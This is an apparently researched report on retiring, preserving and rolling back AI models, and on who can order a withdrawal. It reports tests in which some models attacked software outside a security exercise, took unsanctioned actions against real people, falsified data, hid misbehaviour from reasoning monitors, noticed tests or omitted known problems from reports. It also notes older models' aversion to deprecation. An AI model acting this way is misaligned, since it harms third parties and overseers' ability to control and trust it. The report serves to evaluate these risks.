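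Starlight reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own deprecation and that newer ones are much less so. This could be a sign that Anthropic's promise is working, but Starlight suspects that newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them. Training could also explain the change, since Anthropic said in 2025 that it would partly address the problem by training models to see retirement more positively. The data cannot easily separate these explanations. They are also models' answers to questions about deprecation, which vary a great deal with the setting. Mowshowitz quotes several people who made the same complaint about Anthropic's interview with Sonnet 3.6, saying they had found the model far more expressive than it was there.

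Haggstrom rejects the reasoning itself, arguing that if a company adopts a policy because the opposite policy might provoke its AI into dangerous behavior, it should not have built and released that AI. This is a good objection to relying on the promise for safety, but a weaker one to the promise itself, which costs little to keep and has other justifications. Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismisses the idea that Claude 3 Opus has morally relevant preferences about its retirement as science fiction, but he fully supports archiving weights.

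### What happened to Claude Opus 3

Anthropic has done more than store the weights of one retired model, Claude Opus 3. After retiring it on 5 January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app. Developers can apply for API access, and Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were unusually fond of it and because, when it came out in March 2024, it was the company's best-aligned model, the one whose behavior best matched its developers' intentions. In its retirement interviews, the model asked for a way to keep sharing its thoughts. Anthropic gave it a newsletter, Claude's Corner, with weekly essays for at least three months. Employees review and post the essays but do not edit them.

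Opus 3 is now somewhere between in service and stored. A subscriber can open it at once, but a company would have to apply before moving its software to it. Hardly any company would choose it as an emergency substitute for a 2026 model, because it is more than two years older.

Opus 3 matters more as evidence about cost. Anthropic evidently can keep a retired model running for a limited group, and it describes the arrangement as a step toward a form of preservation it could extend to more models. The case provides no evidence about restarting a model, because Anthropic never switched Opus 3 off.

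### What other developers have said

When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" to give to historians, according to the news site LatestLY. The post was a farewell to the model and set out no policy on preserving weights, so it leaves open what happens to less famous models.

It remained unclear whether OpenAI would keep GPT-4o's weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an independent developer asked whether the company stores the weights of such a model or permanently deletes them. The developer, who was not asking for continued access, also asked whether OpenAI records a model's behavior and known weak points before retiring it. Someone restarting the model later would need that record. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity after some shutdowns, but it does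 not promise to keep any particular model.

Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, though this is one observer's impression from a year ago. Google, xAI and others may well keep their old weights without having promised to, since training a model costs large sums and storing its weights costs almost nothing. Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic was already keeping its weights and that its promise only made the practice formal. A formal promise is still useful to customers, because a company can end an informal practice without telling anyone.

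### Open weights as preservation

Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama avoid most of these uncertainties, because downloaded copies remain usable if the developer fails, changes owner or retires the model. No one else can replace those copies with an updated version under the same name. A hospital that tested a particular version in 2025 can run the same weights in 2030, as long as it maintains the software and hardware they need.

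Open weights were appealing after the Fable 5 suspension, which reached every customer because they all depended on Anthropic's servers. A government can order a developer to stop offering an open-weight model, but it would have to find every copy to make people stop using it. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic was the only major AI company that had not signed an open letter on open weights, although Constantin thought Anthropic had made the same case in June.

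When Anthropic announced its preservation policy, several people replied that it should publish the weights of its retired models. Mowshowitz thought this was unreasonable to ask because the weights would reveal trade secrets. Janus, a co-founder of Anima Labs and a critic of how companies retire models, agreed that Anthropic could reasonably refuse, and suggested that a trusted third party could run the old models if Anthropic did not want to. This would also help in an emergency, because the third party would have a working copy and staff who knew how to run it. But it would also give thieves another organization to steal the weights from.

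The same permanence is a drawback when the fault is in the model itself. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but those who want a dangerous ability the correction removed will keep the old one. Classifiers don't help much either, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave them out.

An open-weight model is best suited as a fallback when its abilities are already widely available, because preserving it adds little danger. For the most capable models, a stored copy under the developer's control offers a better balance of risks, but customers then depend on the developer to restart it.

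### The case for deleting a model

Haggstrom's main argument against Anthropic's promise is about dangerous models. He considers the tests that companies run before release unreliable, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do. People have also kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. He imagined that a future model, which he called "Claude Opus 5 (or whatever)", turned out to be extremely dangerous after some time in use, for example because it could help build biological weapons. Anthropic would then have to shut it down quickly. Keeping the weights might be reckless, because outsiders could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out of the company's computers. He concluded that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and therefore should not have made it.

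Rollback gives little reason to keep a dangerous model, because customers need the version from before the fault. Anthropic could delete the dangerous model and keep its predecessor. Haggstrom's argument applies to the predecessor only if it is also dangerous.

A developer still has two reasons not to delete a withdrawn model immediately. First, the withdrawal may be a mistake, or the developer may be able to fix the problem. If Anthropic had deleted the weights of Fable 5 on the evening of the order, customers would have lost the model for good. Second, researchers need the withdrawn model to find out whether the fallback has the same fault. They can run both versions on the same requests and look for where the faulty behavior begins.

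A reader of Haggstrom's essay proposed a compromise that addresses both points. Researchers would study the dangerous model in a high-security facility with no network connection, and the operator would permanently delete it on a date set beforehand. Anthropic's promise doesn't allow this because it has no exception for dangerous models. Adding one would resolve most of Haggstrom's objection, but Anthropic would then decide for itself when the exception applies.

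Any stored model could be stolen, including a harmless one that a competitor would like to copy. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece, the company wanted to better protect model weights and improve its alignment standards first. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the decision was a precaution and no security incident had prompted it. The company is moving dozens of employees from developing new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards.

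If Anthropic thinks its protection is not yet good enough for its next models, the protection of its old models presumably has some of the same weaknesses, although most of those models are less attractive to steal. The risk that a model copies its own weights is more speculative, but it seemed less remote after a model in training at OpenAI got around its network restrictions in September.

Keeping weights on an offline drive in a vault makes them hard to steal over the internet, but it slows a restart because somebody has to fetch the drive, connect it and check it first. A company could reasonably keep its recent, sound models on a protected internal network and put any it had withdrawn as dangerous in the vault.

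A court or regulator could also order a company to delete a model, for instance because the company had no right to use some of the training data. Such an order would override Anthropic's promise. Successive models from one company probably share much of their training data, so a company that had to delete its newest model for this reason might also have to delete the earlier models it would fall back on.

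### What a restart needs besides the weights

Weights are no use without several other things, some of which a company can easily lose.

The smallest thing needed to run stored weights again is the tokenizer, a program that splits text into word fragments and gives each a number. The model was trained with a particular numbering, so a different tokenizer would give it scrambled input. Each model also needs conversations in a particular format, with markers that show where the user's turn begins. The tokenizer and the format take up very little space, so a company has no good reason not to store them with the weights.

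The inference code, which carries out the model's calculations on the chips, is more trouble because companies constantly rewrite it to make it faster or to suit new models. To restart an old model, engineers need either the old code or a new version that still handles the old design correctly. Keeping every old design working takes engineers away from more profitable work. A company can instead pack the old code and its supporting software into a container, a sealed bundle that should run the same way years later. Containers need less maintenance, but security problems will sometimes force a change, and a container may not run well on the chips the company buys next.

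Companies replace their chips every few years, and the new ones may handle numbers differently or need a different compiler. The resulting errors can be hard to spot, as Anthropic found with a compiler bug in August 2025. Many customers were using the affected models daily and could complain, but a model restored after a year in storage has no recent users who would notice if its answers had become slightly worse.

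The company could restart the old model with the safety classifiers it used when the model was retired, but those will miss attacks people have invented since. The current classifiers are probably the better choice, but the company would need to test them with the old model first. It designed them around newer models, so they may block harmless requests or overlook something particular to the old one. Classifiers are also models, so running them takes some additional computing power.

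All of this requires people who know how the old model worked. Some will have left, and others will be busy with the emergency that made the restart necessary. Customers also need the model name to work again in the API, and companies that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have to wait for those platforms to restore it too. When Fable 5 returned, those companies waited longer than Anthropic's own customers, even though every component was only weeks old.

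Upkeep starts to decline before a model's retirement. Anthropic warns that deprecated models are likely to be less reliable than active ones. A model that received little maintenance in its last months may be in poor condition when the company stores it.

### Storage against memory

The difference in cost between keeping a model and running it is enormous. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and assume that each takes up one byte. The weights then occupy

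10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes)

At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, which is typical of cloud storage, one copy of a one-terabyte model costs $20 a month to store. A careful company would keep three copies in different places, for $60 a month. Storing thirty such models this way would cost $21,600 a year. This is far less than one engineer's salary, so Anthropic was right to call its promise low-cost.

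To answer requests, a model's weights have to be in the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations. An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, or 13 chips

The chips also need memory for data on each conversation in progress. Servers usually contain eight such chips, so one running copy would take two servers with 16 chips. Together the chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 280 for the conversations. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the copy costs $48 an hour, or $34,560 for a 30-day month. Running one copy costs about 1,700 times as much as storing one.

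Prices change, and a model of this size can fit on a single server with newer chips, which have more memory. Serving it would still cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as storing it. This difference explains how Anthropic can promise to store every model indefinitely while saying it cannot afford to serve them all.

Mowshowitz describes the same choice for requests to old models. The company can keep a copy running, which is expensive, or start one when someone asks, which is slow. Serving old models would be cheaper if users accepted some delay and less reliability, though he did not know even the order of magnitude of the costs. In an emergency, customers would probably accept a short delay, because they would otherwise have no model.

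### How long a restart might take

The first step is to move the weights from storage into the chips' memory. This takes at least as long as the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. The following are the minimum times for one terabyte at some plausible speeds.

| Where the weights come from | Assumed speed (gigabytes per second) | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary hard drive | 0.2 | 83 minutes |
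| A modest network connection | 1.25 | 13 minutes |
| A fast data center network | 5 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Fast drives in both servers, each loading half | 20 in total | 50 seconds |

If OpenAI kept a model of this size on a single hard drive, reading it would take well over an hour. Fast drives inside the servers are nearly 100 times quicker, but then the company has to leave the weights on those servers. Starting the model takes longer than the table suggests, because the software also has to check the files, divide the weights among the chips and prepare its calculations.

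Suppose a popular model needs about 1,000 copies. Once the first copy is running, its servers can send the weights to a second pair of servers, and both pairs can then send them on, so the number of copies doubles each round. Ten rounds produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. At 3 minutes 20 seconds a round, that takes about 33 minutes. It also takes more than 16,000 chips, but withdrawing the other model would free some of these.

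Under these assumptions, moving the weights takes less than an hour. Checking the model and shifting customers to it safely would take much longer. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return ChatGPT users to a version of GPT-4o they had been using days before. A model that has spent six months in storage could hardly return faster, and if the inference code no longer worked with it, its return could take weeks.

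A company could rehearse restarting a retired model once a month. Engineers would load the stored model on 16 chips, ask it a few thousand questions and compare the answers with ones recorded before its retirement. At $3 per chip-hour, a four-hour rehearsal would cost $192, compared with $34,560 for keeping one copy running all month. The engineers' time would cost more than the chips. Each rehearsal would show whether the files, the code and the current chips still worked together, and the company could then give customers a measured restart time.

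Restarting Opus 4.1 in December 2026 should still be fairly easy. AWS is due to run the model for some customers until 8 January 2027, so somebody will still be maintaining software that works with it. After that date, Anthropic would have to rely on its own archive.

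## Whether the older model can do the work, and whether it is safer

Customers who can roll back to an earlier model still need it to do the jobs they had given to the newer one, without the fault that caused the withdrawal. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, published a few days before the suspension, show how much ability customers can lose in a rollback. There is more safety evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which outside testers have also compared.

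### How much ability a rollback costs

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, reporting its abilities and risks. In the scores R&D World (2026) collected from Anthropic's card, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on every test with a result for both. It led by only 1.6 percentage points on two tests of operating a computer, but by 10.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects. The lead was wider still on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks from the AI company Cognition that requires professional-quality code. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives scores of 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8.

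Customers can't work out from these averages how many of their own jobs would fail after a rollback. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 solved 80.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. If Fable 5 solved every task that Opus 4.8 solved, Opus 4.8 would fail on 13.5% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed (10.8 of every 80). But the two models may succeed on different tasks, and the share could be as high as 38.5% (30.8 of every 80) if Fable 5 solved every task that Opus 4.8 failed.

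In general, if the newer model solves *N*% of the tasks and the older one solves *O*%, the share of the newer model's successes that the older one misses lies between

(*N* − *O*) / *N* and (100 − *O*) / *N*

with a ceiling of 100%. The table applies this to five tests, assuming that a model either passes or fails each task.

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of Fable 5's successes that Opus 4.8 misses |
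|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer's screen) | 85.0% | 83.4% | 1.9% to 19.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (using typed commands) | 84.3% | 82.7% | 1.9% to 20.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 95.0% | 88.6% | 6.7% to 12.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.0% | 69.2% | 13.5% to 38.5% |
| FrontierCode (difficult professional code) | 29.3% | 13.4% | 54.3% to 100% |

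Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 have almost equal scores on OSWorld-Verified, yet up to a fifth of the tasks that Fable 5 completed could fail on Opus 4.8. On FrontierCode, more than half of the tasks that Fable 5 completed would fail on Opus 4.8. Customers can find out how the older model would handle their own jobs only by running them on both models.

Anthropic found that Fable 5's lead grew with the length of the task, probably in part because mistakes accumulate over more steps. If a newer model gets each step right 99% of the time and an older one 98%, and a single mistake ruins the job, the newer model would finish 90% of ten-step jobs and the older one 82%. With 100 steps, they would finish 37% and 13%. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this exaggerates the effect, but a difference that hardly matters in a short task can still make the older model impractical for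 a long one.

Independent tests also put Fable 5 ahead. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored four points above Opus 4.8, the next-best model, on the research firm Artificial Analysis's combined index. Fable 5 recalled facts more accurately than any other model, but it ranked only 15th on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The newest model was therefore not an obvious choice for jobs in which a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, such as checking drug doses.

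Some customers also lost less than the scores suggest, because Opus 4.8 was already answering their flagged requests. Mythos 5, which has no cybersecurity classifiers, scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, probably because its classifiers sent some of the tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had therefore lost most of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 on that test before the government intervened.

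The size of the gap also depends on the field. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7 on a test of answers for clinicians, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5. Both score 95.5 on another version of the test, which covers points that doctors agree on. A health service that used GPT-6 Astra for common questions could probably go back to GPT-5.6 Sol without its patients noticing.

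### What breaks when software moves to another model

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made an early attempt to measure how behavior changes between versions. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composites fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. GPT-4 got better at questions that required combining several facts. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

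Nobody uses those models now, but the results explain why changing versions in either direction can break customers' software. The formatting marks made no difference to a person reading the answer, but they broke any program that expected bare code. The model hadn't necessarily become worse at programming. Customers who went back from June to March would have had the opposite problem if they had since written software that failed when there were no marks to strip.

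Later research has concentrated on companies that have to switch models because a provider is retiring the one they use. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studies how open-source applications cope with retirements by matching changes in their code to the providers' official shutdown dates. It cites earlier evidence that overall scores can hide regressions, meaning individual tasks that used to work and no longer do. It also points out that programmers often ignore warnings that a software library is out of date, because they can keep their old copy, an option that customers of a retired model don't have.

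*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio moved its product between OpenAI models. Its method has four main steps:

1. Run a fixed set of test tasks on the new model and note which ones fail.
2. Rewrite the instructions for the failed tasks, following the provider's guide to the new model.
3. Repeat both steps until every test passes.
4. Run the customers' current workload as a final check, and add any new failures to the test set.

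Tursio's first move took a couple of months, and this method cut that to a couple of weeks. These are one company's estimates for its own product, and some of the saving may have come from experience. Two weeks is still a long time after a withdrawal. A company that lost Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and needed two weeks to move its software would have finished on 26 June, five days before the model came back.

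It can be hard to tell whether an older model can do the work, partly because instructions written for one model may not suit another. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which presents a framework for choosing a replacement model, warns against judging a candidate with instructions that don't suit it. An engineer can easily make this mistake in an emergency by sending an older model the instructions written for its successor. The engineer may see poor answers and conclude that the model can't do the job, even though it did the same job well two months earlier with different instructions.

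The same paper estimates that providers force such a move on each product about once a year. Companies therefore get regular practice at moving to a newer model, but few have a reason to practice returning to an older one, even though the same test set would work for both.

### Why going back can be harder than moving forward

For jobs a customer already had before the upgrade, going back should be the easier move, because the customer has instructions that worked with the older model and probably records of its answers. Price usually isn't an obstacle either. Opus 4.8, for example, cost half as much as Fable 5.

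A rollback can lose more work after customers start giving the newer model harder jobs. Suppose a company gives 100 jobs a day to an older model, which completes 90 of them. A newer model completes 95, including the same 90. If the company rolled back immediately, it would lose five of its 95 successes, or about 5%. But the company sees that the newer model is better and adds 40 harder jobs a day, of which the newer model completes 30 and the older one would complete five. Rolling back now would lose 30 of 125 successes, or 24%. Neither model has changed, so a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks would still show the same small gap.

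Companies also remove software that the older model needed. Anthropic tested its models on the video game Pokémon FireRed, which earlier Claude models struggled to play even with extra software that gave them maps and information about the game's state. Fable 5 finished the game using only the images on the screen. A company that upgraded to a model like this might sensibly delete similar software from its own product to save the cost of maintaining it. After a rollback, the older model would need that software again.

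A workflow can also depend on something that the older model does less well. In another of Anthropic's tests, the models played the card game Slay the Spire and could keep notes in files. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. If a company had built a month-long project around notes that Fable 5 wrote for itself, Opus 4.8 could open the same files but would probably benefit much less from them.

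Unfinished work is probably the hardest to move to an older model. If Fable 5 had rewritten half of a company's program, the company could ask Opus 4.8 to finish the job, wait for Fable 5 to become available again, or discard the new work and return to the original program. Customers can limit this risk by dividing long projects into stages that each end with a working product.

### When the older model is safer

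The case for rollback is clearest when only the new model has a dangerous ability. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the new model found and exploited software vulnerabilities in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The higher figure must describe the model without its cybersecurity classifiers, because Anthropic (2026) found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks when the classifiers are on. If the classifiers had failed completely, moving everyone to Opus 4.8 would have removed most of this ability.

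Going back one version does not always remove a dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defenses and asked several models to break into it without help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A customer or government worried about this ability in GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore gain little by returning to GPT-6 Astra, though attacks would be slower and more expensive. The older model typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer one.

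AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and its network had no human defenders. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often the models would succeed against a real company, but the comparison between models is more reliable because they all faced the same conditions.

An older model can also behave more safely when no one has asked for anything dangerous. AISI gave three OpenAI models difficult security exercises in simulations where internet access seemed to be on by accident, and counted how often each carried out a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other programs depend on) against targets outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain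 attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

The percentages depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gave GPT-6 Astra a lower rate on AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs (about 12%). When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to two of 500. The clearer instructions cut the rate by a factor of about 30, while going back to GPT-5.6 Sol cut the higher rate reported later by a factor of less than five. Customers who can state exactly what a model may access should do so before considering an older version.

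The models may also have detected that they were in a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected them. AISI had turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

### When the older model is worse

The newer model did better on most of OpenAI's own tests. The table shows some of those results alongside AISI's result. Each figure is the rate of an unwanted outcome, so lower is better.

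| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy outside a difficult security exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm in simulated office work, under default instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
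| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacked software outside a security exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-6 Astra because of AISI's finding, its customers would have moved to GPT-5.6 Sol, which attacked outside software less often but ignored warnings more than three times as often. Customers who used the model to process email would have had a particular reason to object, because strangers can hide instructions in an email, and GPT-5.6 Sol was about three times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to follow them in Gray Swan's tests.

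OpenAI's decoy test and AISI's test both measure whether a model goes beyond the limits of a hard security exercise, but they rank the two models in opposite order. The decoy test used only two planted targets, and OpenAI warned that a rate of zero did not show that GPT-6 Astra would respect every boundary. OpenAI also said that its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning the general rule.

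Another reason to be cautious about the newer model's apparent advantage is that it is better at noticing tests. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2.8%. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference remained when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, which had only three days to run its tests, thought the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence in either direction.

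GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. In tests where OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, and its reasoning contained less evidence of misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. Supervisors who rely on reading a model's reasoning might therefore prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, which is easier to catch even though it misbehaves more often in most of these tests.

Newer versions don't always improve on safety either. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most safety tests, but was more likely to leave known problems out of its reports. OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which requests it refuses. Mowshowitz thinks that equal scores amount to a decline in safety, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

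Anthropic's models show a similar mix. Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behavior roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, so any security team that went back to Mythos Preview in June may have gotten a slightly better-behaved model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely corrected this in its own app through the system prompt, but a company running a support service through the API would have had to write its own instructions, and might have been better off with an older model.

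### Faults that several versions share

After the Fable 5 suspension, customers may have returned to a model with the same supposed fault. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. At least eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the report could check it fairly easily on the models still in service.

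Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, allow. The others are how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If governments used such a scale, they would be less likely to withdraw a model over something its predecessor can also do. A rollback could usually fix a jailbreak that scored high on the first criterion.

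Misaligned behavior can also occur across versions and companies. AISI found that agents in one of its own security tests had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. It had run the test 122 times with several models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol may do this less often, but a customer who chose it as a fallback for this reason could not assume it never would.

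### How a fault passes from one version to the next

Successive models from one company often have a common origin, so they may share faults. A developer may train an existing model further instead of starting again, as OpenAI intends to do with GPT-6.1 Astra, and the new version inherits any faults in the old weights. Separately trained models may still share data. If someone has planted false information in a dataset that the developer uses for three generations, all three may learn it. Developers also reuse training methods. If OpenAI had kept the reward signal that made GPT-4o flatter people, a later model could have had the same fault.

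A model can also learn from another model's output. Anthropic says the training data for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 included text generated by other models. Developers can produce such examples cheaply, and the obvious precaution is to remove any that show unwanted behavior.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether that precaution works. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They filtered the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In a similar experiment, students picked up a teacher's harmful tendencies even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

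Traits generally did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models. They did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because both started from the same weights. A customer who wants a fallback unlikely to share a hidden fault therefore has some reason to prefer a model built from a different base, even if it is less familiar. However, the experiments involved deliberate training on one teacher's output, and ordinary training mixes many sources, which may dilute the effect.

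These routes carry faults forward in time, so versions from before a fault began don't have it. The hard part is finding out when it began. People often notice a fault in the newest model because they are testing that model hardest, but it may have been present for several versions. If a fault persists once it appears, engineers can find its start efficiently by testing a version from the middle of the series, then searching the earlier half if that version has the fault or the later half if it doesn't. With six versions, this takes at most three rounds.

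Each round can still require many requests if the fault is rare. If the new model misbehaves once in 10,000 requests, engineers would need to see the old one handle about 30,000 without a failure to be 95% sure that it doesn't misbehave as often. A developer can run that many overnight if a computer can recognize the failure, but not if a person has to read each answer. In the first hours after a withdrawal, the company might have to move customers to an older version before it knows whether that version is sound.

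### Weaker safeguards on older models

An older model that lacks the fault may still have weaker protection against other problems. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked cybersecurity requests. In one Anthropic test, an automated attacker spent up to 400 turns trying to get help with simple hacking tasks, and Fable 5 resisted it better than the company's earlier public models. An outside tester also found Fable 5's safeguards against such requests stronger than those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

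Older models from OpenAI have known weaknesses too. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons with little resistance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better, but it came out within days of GPT-4.1, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for developers late in 2026.

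Attackers have also had longer to study older models. OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on it than GPT-6 Astra. The test is therefore a poor guide to how the models compare in ordinary use, but it resembles the situation after a withdrawal, when customers return to a model whose weaknesses people already know.

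How much this matters depends on what the older model can do. A model that rarely manages to exploit a vulnerability is less dangerous, even with weak safeguards, than one that usually succeeds and has strong but imperfect safeguards.

### Which withdrawals an older version can cure

The table shows how far going back helps with four reasons for withdrawing a model.

| Reason for withdrawal | Does an older version cure it? | Example |
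|---|---|---|
| Misuse ability | Yes, if customers go back to a version that lacks the ability | GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra always did |
| Misaligned behavior | Sometimes, though the older version may misbehave in other ways | GPT-5.6 Sol attacked outside software less often than GPT-6 Astra but ignored more warnings |
| Quality fault | Usually, if the fault came with the new weights, but not if it lies in software that both versions use | Going back cured GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but Anthropic's serving faults that summer affected both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
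| Legal order | Yes, if the order leaves the older version alone, whether or not that version is safer | The order of June 2026 covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not Opus 4.8 |

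## Who can order a withdrawal, and whether anyone must keep a replacement ready

Customers can return to an older model after a legal order only if the order does not cover that model and somebody has kept it running. The European Commission, the US government and the developer itself can each take a model out of service. Their rules mostly concern the danger a model poses and contain little about what its users will do without it.

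### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test models and require companies to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

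The article reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It sets no notice period. The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but it doesn't have to. If, during the dialogue, the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. A provider that wanted time to move its customers would probably have to ask for it during the dialogue.

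Article 93 does not mention customers or what they would use instead. The Commission could consider the disruption when it decides what is "appropriate", but the article doesn't oblige it to. The article also refers only to "the model", so it is unclear whether a request could cover earlier versions built from the same weights.

The European Commission can act faster in an emergency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens the proceedings that can lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. The regulation gives providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, but only if the Commission is considering a fine. It took effect on 10 August, according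 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

If a company that builds products on someone else's model complains about the provider, and the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before dropping the case. The rules on opening and closing proceedings give no similar right to a company that would lose a model it depends on.

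A European withdrawal would presumably apply only to the EU market. Providers usually know roughly where a customer is, so they could block customers in the EU and keep serving everyone else. Anthropic could not do the same under the American order because that order was based on nationality.

### The US government

The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. US law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export. The firm warns that this "deemed export" rule can affect companies that only use a model. A company might break the rule unknowingly if its software automatically sent a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model.

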